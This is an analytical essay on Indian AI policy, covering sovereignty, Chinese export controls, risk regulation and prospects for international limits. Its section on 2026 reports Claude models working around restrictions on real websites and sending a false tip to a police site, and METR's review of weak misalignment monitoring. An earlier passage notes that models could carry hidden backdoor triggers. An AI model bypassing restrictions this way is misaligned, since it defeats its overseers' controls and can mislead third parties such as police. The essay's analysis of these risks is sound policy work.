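A US decision did the most to strengthen the other side's case. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). It did so because of the models' hacking abilities. Washington had lifted the controls by 9 July, as FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) noted, but a company that had built its work around those models would have had to stop for weeks.

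The block sharpened an Indian argument about AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on. Definitions of sovereignty range from building everything at home to having secure choices among suppliers. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasted Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who wants India to be the world's capital of AI uses, with Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, a company that builds Indian models, who had warned of "technological colonisation". Analysts at the broker Bernstein sided with Raghavan. Kanchwala's *India Risks Permanent Dependence On Foreign AI Tools* reported that they think applications alone are not enough, because whoever controls the underlying models will decide who can compete. Arun's worry that buying chips from abroad stunts research at home applies at least as strongly to models.

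The government has put a modest amount of money behind this view. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (then roughly US$1.25 billion) over five years. At US$200 million a model, that would pay for about six frontier training runs, with nothing left for staff, failed experiments or the mission's other work. The mission offers more than 38,000 high-end GPUs at about a third of the global price, according to Outlook Business' *Govts and tech firms are expanding AI infra*. The largest American companies each have close to a million GPUs or more.

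Even those 38,000 may be more than India can use now. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Democratising Access* (2025) described India's compute as growing to match demand. Ten months later Rhodium Group found the capacity "severely underutilized" despite the subsidy, while investors had committed over US$300 billion to Indian data centres that would mostly serve customers abroad. Outlook Business blames missing software, data and security tools for idle chips in general. The underuse is roughly what Reddy and colleagues had feared when they complained that nobody had measured demand. It also supports Pai's emphasis on diffusion, since more chips won't help a hospital that has no usable records.

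India's results in building AI models are mixed. Rhodium's analysts write that its efforts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls". But India has just unveiled Chariot-1, a family of foundation models from the IndiaAI Mission, and Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model is cheap and handles Indian languages that are still difficult for American models. These products are useful, and they are closer to the smaller models for Indian needs that Reddy and colleagues recommended in 2024 than to a rival for Anthropic or OpenAI.

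Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, compared India with the United Arab Emirates and concluded that full sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. That seems right given India's present budget. A model built in India would still be available if the country lost access to foreign models, but for now it would not match them.

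### Whether the open models will keep coming

Supporters of open weights have a direct answer to the June episode. A Hindustan Times opinion piece, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), argues that a Chinese model running on rented chips in an Indian data centre gives India more control than an American model reached over the internet. Because the weights are a file, the developer sees none of the data and can't switch the model off. This is the disaggregated structure from the 2024 paper, with China supplying one stage. But the piece takes sabotage too lightly, since a model could carry a hidden flaw that a particular input triggers, even without a connection to China. It correctly says that proprietary models could carry such flaws too, but India has more reason to expect one from China, whose army faces India's.

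A model that has already been downloaded can't be recalled, so the risk is losing access to future ones. The same writers thought China might cut off access to its leading models within 18 months. They cited gallium, germanium and rare-earth technology, which China exported freely until they became strategically useful. Kotasthane and colleagues prefer the example of solar panels, which China never restricted because it profited from selling them everywhere. Few countries could quickly replace Chinese gallium, so solar panels are the better comparison only as long as buyers can quickly find other good models.

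On 16 October 2026, sooner than either group might have expected, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters, and told exporters to start registering certain transfers immediately. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft does not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, exempts technology already in the public domain and offers simpler licences for open-source releases. Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that the criteria include training that takes more than 10²⁶ operations, more than two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Licences for open releases would be close to automatic, and WAICO members would get extra help.

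Kotasthane and colleagues predicted almost this design, with capability limits, different rules for weights and for online access, and favours for members of China's club. The legal machinery appeared about two years earlier than they expected. They may still be right about when it will start restricting releases, because DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, soon won approval for global use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), which drew on the same account. India can still download the models. But Beijing will now know about each major release beforehand, and once the rules are final it could stop one by refusing a licence.

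How much India would lose from a ban depends on what Kotasthane and colleagues call the compensation delay, the time other countries' laboratories would need to replace the Chinese models. If that took only a few months, they argue, a ban would hardly reduce the supply of open models. If it took 12 to 18 months, Beijing would have real bargaining power over developing countries that had built on Chinese models. They think the delay is hard to estimate. In August they put Chinese companies roughly six months behind American laboratories, and Sebastian Raschka put the gap between open and closed models at about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). But Kotasthane and colleagues also found that the open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lagged the Chinese ones, so India would be further behind after a ban than it is now.

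Other laboratories might also find it harder to catch up. American developers can build on Chinese releases too, so a Chinese ban would slow them. Chinese models are close to the frontier partly because of distillation, which American companies are trying to stop. American companies may also choose to keep their open models below the frontier. Matthan wrote in Mint in October 2025 that he had lost some of his faith in open weights after reading that OpenAI had deliberately done this for safety reasons.

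Most civilian work can tolerate a delay of six months or even a year. BasisPoint Insight's *What Silicon Valley’s Open-Weight AI Push Means for India* describes a hypothetical bank that runs an American open model on its own servers for work involving customer accounts and uses Sarvam for routine queries in Hindi or Tamil. A Chinese ban would barely affect such a bank. Cyber defence is different because an attacker with the latest model could find flaws that a defender's older model misses. Reddy and colleagues were right to treat security uses separately, but neither they nor the August paper explains how India would get assured access to a frontier model in an emergency.

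Pai and their co-authors therefore make the better case for how to spend most of the money, at least while several countries release good models. But their list of skills to build at home leaves out an important one, training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning depends on others releasing new models. If they stopped, a team that had trained a mid-sized model could attempt a larger one. This is perhaps the best argument for Sarvam and Chariot-1, even if neither catches up with the leaders. Such a team would still need chips, and the Hindustan Times writers concede that every GPU running AI models in India is an American design.

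## AI risk, regulation and international agreements

Adopting other countries' models quickly makes sense only if those models are reasonably safe. In 2023 and 2024 Pai and co-authors called the most extreme dangers speculative and worried more about a few companies controlling the technology. Pai's own 2023 columns express similar views. Incidents at Anthropic have since made it harder to defend calling those dangers speculative, and they are also relevant to whether rival governments could ever agree to limit AI.

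### What the governance paper counts as danger

In a marginal note headed "AI Hype and Doomerism", Reddy and colleagues wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for regulation while "hyping speculative existential threats". They sided with unnamed experts who saw more immediate risks in concentrated market power and a lack of accountability.

Reddy and colleagues return to the subject in a section on the "real risks" of general-purpose models, where they mainly criticise a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. Over 1,000 signatories asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. They also asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", a line quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. In response, Reddy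 and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write as AI Snake Oil and had argued that the letter exaggerated hypothetical risks and ignored real ones, such as people relying too much on inaccurate tools and companies centralising power.

Reddy and colleagues also noted that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI, which were already ahead, wanted a new agency and licences for the most powerful tools. They therefore advise governments to guard against regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them.

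The paper gives no argument of its own that loss of control is unlikely. It comes closest in a passage doubting that models can keep growing, because good data may run out and large models may cost too much to run. That is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't address whether people could control a more capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor later set out a fuller position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can remain in control of it without drastic policy measures.

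About a year after ChatGPT's release, the Takshashila Institution asked an open-source forum for comments on the draft. In that request, Takshashila Institution's *RFC*, an unnamed member of the team wrote that existential risks were "not immediate concerns, given the current state of AI". This claim is more careful than "speculative" because it is tied to the state of AI at the time and can be reassessed as AI changes.

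Reddy and colleagues judge AI policy by five values. The first is human flourishing. They prefer systems that help workers to systems that replace them, and cite an OECD warning that 27% of jobs are at high risk of automation. The second is democracy, where they worry about biased decisions on hiring, credit and policing, deepfakes that sway voters, and surveillance like China's. The third is a stable global order, which covers the diversity of suppliers and the military balance. The fourth calls for competition at every stage of the AI supply chain. The fifth is planetary sustainability, which covers the electricity and water that large models consume.

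Reddy and colleagues do not rank these values, which can conflict with one another and with safety. A company with few rivals can spend longer on testing, so a concentrated market may be safer in that one respect. Fully open models weaken the incumbents, but Reddy and colleagues concede that such models make controls against misuse harder to enforce. Their discussion of a stable global order covers only supply and relative power, though a serious AI accident that crossed borders would also belong there.

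They argue that regulation should be more cautious when an application's stakes are higher. They recommend something like the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, which gives organisations a voluntary method for finding and managing risks. A shopping assistant would then face little scrutiny, while a system that helps decide police investigations would face a great deal. This approach suits harms that come from how people use a model but is less useful for dangers that come from the model itself.

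### What Pai has written alone

Pai's clearest statement on AI safety is his Mint column of 14 August 2023, *How To Govern The AI Industry Must Be Accorded High Priority*. In it, Pai (2023) compared the AI companies' appeals for regulation with the "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt" that established telecoms companies had spread 20 years earlier. Pai, who had worked on telecoms policy, suspected the AI companies of wanting to keep out new entrants and gain power over public policy. He argued that if OpenAI and Google really thought their products were dangerous, they could stop developing them.

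Pai's suspicion about the companies' motives was reasonable, since companies that can afford lawyers can get a licence more easily, and he said only that the motive was "partly" commercial. His point about stopping is weaker, because if one company stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, so it could sincerely want a rule that bound everyone. The danger could also be real whatever the companies' motives are. The June 2026 block on Anthropic's models showed that regulation has not always protected incumbents.

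Pai was not arguing against regulation. Two months later, *The techno-optimist’s agenda must heed the consequences too*, published in Mint, replied to the "techno-optimist manifesto" of Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist. Pai expressed faith in technology, free markets and human ingenuity, but feared that the manifesto undermined the cause it was meant to promote. In *The Acorn*, he summed up the reply as a belief that "the steering wheel is more important than the accelerator".

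By February 2025, Pai had turned his attention to the diffusion of AI. In *India Can Play a Role in Shaping How AI Diffuses Through Society*, Pai (2025) observed that anyone with above-average computer skills could now hope to run a model close to the state of the art. Criminals can do the same, which makes licensing a handful of big companies less useful as a safeguard.

Pai's turn to diffusion is a change of emphasis. In his known texts, he does not withdraw his 2023 position or discuss the AI safety summits, a treaty to limit AI, or the incidents of 2026.

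### How "speculative" looks in 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had run into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Fortune described a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

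These were small failures of control that happened outside any simulation. They do not show that a model sought power, resisted shutdown or could have done serious damage. A system may bypass an obstacle simply to finish its task. But the worry about loss of control has always been partly that more capable systems with more access would do the same.

The evaluation group METR addressed the larger risk on 20 October, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that don't behave as their developers intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for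 confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's review does not support the view that disaster is imminent. It is still a problem for Reddy and colleagues' argument, because limited capability is a poor safeguard when the industry is working to remove the limits. Forecasts of human extinction can still fairly be called speculative, but the idea that AI systems will get round their developers' restrictions no longer can, because Anthropic has documented them doing so.

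The same evidence supports the paper's concern about accountability. The Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Reddy and colleagues treated weak accountability as a concern that competes with existential risk, but here it makes the size of that risk harder to judge.

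But their application-based rule would have missed these cases. The incidents happened during Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so a regulator would have had no hospital or bank application whose stakes it could assess. Catching them would require duties that apply to the developer whatever the model's eventual use, such as reporting incidents and admitting outside reviewers.

### India's guidelines compared with the paper

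The Carnegie Endowment noted in November 2024 that since 2022 India's government had swung between a hands-off approach to regulating AI and a more interventionist one. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, but around the same time the IT ministry published a blueprint for a digital law that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems".

A committee that the ministry set up in July 2025 mostly favoured a hands-off approach. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from the week of the New Delhi summit, the committee found that existing laws could deal with many AI risks. It recommended targeted amendments and voluntary measures before any new statute. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means preferring responsible innovation to caution when other things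 are equal.

Much of this resembles the 2024 paper. Reddy and colleagues also wanted scrutiny to vary with risk and worried about market concentration, which the committee lists as a systemic risk. Both groups favour small models, which the committee likes partly because they use fewer resources. These ideas were common by 2026, so the resemblance does not show that the committee drew on the paper.

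The committee's seven principles do not include competition, which is one of the paper's five values. Although the committee favours innovation, it lists loss of control as a risk, which Reddy and colleagues set aside, and wants mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors to reduce it. It also proposes a national system for reporting AI incidents and more resources for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which would develop tests and draft standards.

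Enforcement is the weak point. The Press Information Bureau concedes that current voluntary frameworks have no legal force and that it is unclear how developers, deployers and users should share liability. An incident database will miss the worst cases if companies can choose what to report.

The government may already be moving away from self-regulation. In *India's AI Reckoning*, Jain and Tiwari (2026) wrote in August that American restrictions on advanced models and alarming UN findings on safety standards had shattered its confidence in that approach. They want a comprehensive law that protects workers and makes India less vulnerable to foreign pressure. By their account, Delhi turned towards regulation because it feared losing access to AI as well as what AI might do.

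### Why rivals might refuse limits, or accept them

Reddy and colleagues left open whether there was a valid argument for harmonising AI governance across countries. Realism suggests that harmonisation would be difficult. A government that cannot check whether its rival is keeping to a limit has to assume that the rival may cheat, because no higher authority will punish cheating. It will also resist a limit that preserves the rival's lead. A cap on AI capability would face both problems, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and a freeze today would leave American laboratories ahead of Chinese ones, with India behind both.

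Pai's co-author Bharath Reddy reached a similar conclusion in a solo article for the Indian Express on 25 September 2026. The United States and China are unlikely to limit the development of more capable systems, according to the article's headline on the Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

In writing on other subjects, Pai is more supportive of international rules than a strict realist would be. In October 2024, Pai wrote in *The Acorn* that global governance has to catch up with satellite technology and that a monopoly in space is bad for the world. In March 2024, Pai complained that Western disregard for global norms was endangering everyone. It is unknown whether Pai would apply either view to AI.

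People who want limits on AI can also argue from the national interest. If a system escaped human control, the damage would spread beyond the country that built it, so a government that helps prevent this protects its own citizens. An essay in The India Forum (2026) called superintelligent AI (systems more capable than the best human minds at every mental task) the biggest threat of all, and said it would be unwise for India to "sleepwalk into AI adoption". Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a report calling for a global compact on extreme risks, including cyber escalation, biological threats and loss of control. Its central argument is that such harms could be too catastrophic and irreversible for governments to learn from. Most safety rules, such as those in aviation, draw heavily on lessons from past accidents.

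The two sides disagree about how likely an AI race is to end in a loss of control. Suppose a country gains B by racing ahead while its rival holds back, but racing adds a probability p of losing control, which would do the country harm L. Racing is worthwhile only if B is greater than p × L. If the lead is worth 10 and the harm is 1,000, racing is worthwhile only if p is below 1%. A leader who thinks the danger is speculative will put p near zero and race, while one who puts it at 5% has a selfish reason to hold back, as long as the rival does too.

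Part of the realist objection still holds because of that last condition. When its rival is already racing, a country that holds back removes only some of the danger and gives up the lead, so both countries may race even though each would prefer that neither did. Better evidence of danger would make an agreement more attractive, but the countries would still need a way to check on each other.

The Cold War shows that rivals can sometimes verify each other's compliance with arms agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite. In 1987 they accepted inspectors at each other's bases. Governments could perhaps count large data centres in the same way. China's draft export rules use the amount of computation in a training run as one criterion, although officials would depend on companies to report it honestly.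 Counting chips would not reveal a better algorithm or stop anyone from running a model that is already public.

The Pioneer's *Global AI framework* offers the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, arguing that it has given countries an imperfect but working channel for monitoring and compliance. India would be hard to persuade, since it has always refused to sign the treaty, largely because only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 are recognised as nuclear powers. An AI treaty modelled on it would lock in the lead of the countries that already have frontier models.

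Arun (2025), in *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?*, concludes from this that India will have a serious voice in such talks only if it produces cutting-edge models. If he is right, following the advice to concentrate on applications would weaken India's diplomatic position, a drawback Pai and co-authors have not accounted for. India has other things to bargain with, including a very large market, but without a frontier laboratory it cannot offer to limit its own frontier development.

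### What the New Delhi summit tested

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The magazine Civil Society reported that over 80 countries endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, which presents AI as a global public good that must be democratised. The magazine's writer thought the declaration "said all the right things". Such declarations are political statements that create no legal duties, and no inspector checks whether signatories comply.

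The first summit in the series, held in Britain in November 2023, was smaller and more concerned with danger. According to Gulf News' *The Bletchley Declaration and the future of AI*, 28 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States, China and India. The United States had widened its chip controls against China only weeks earlier, yet both governments endorsed the same concerns about AI.

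Realists can accept all of this, because governments sign freely when signing requires them to give up nothing. The number of signatories roughly tripled over two years, while the subject broadened from safety to access, on which agreement is easier. Pai made a related point about climate policy in December 2023, calling international agreement "the easy part" and saying that the difficulty lay in getting diverse societies to cooperate from day to day. International agreement on AI is still incomplete. Neither declaration required the United States or China to give up a system it could otherwise build, so the summits did not show whether they would.
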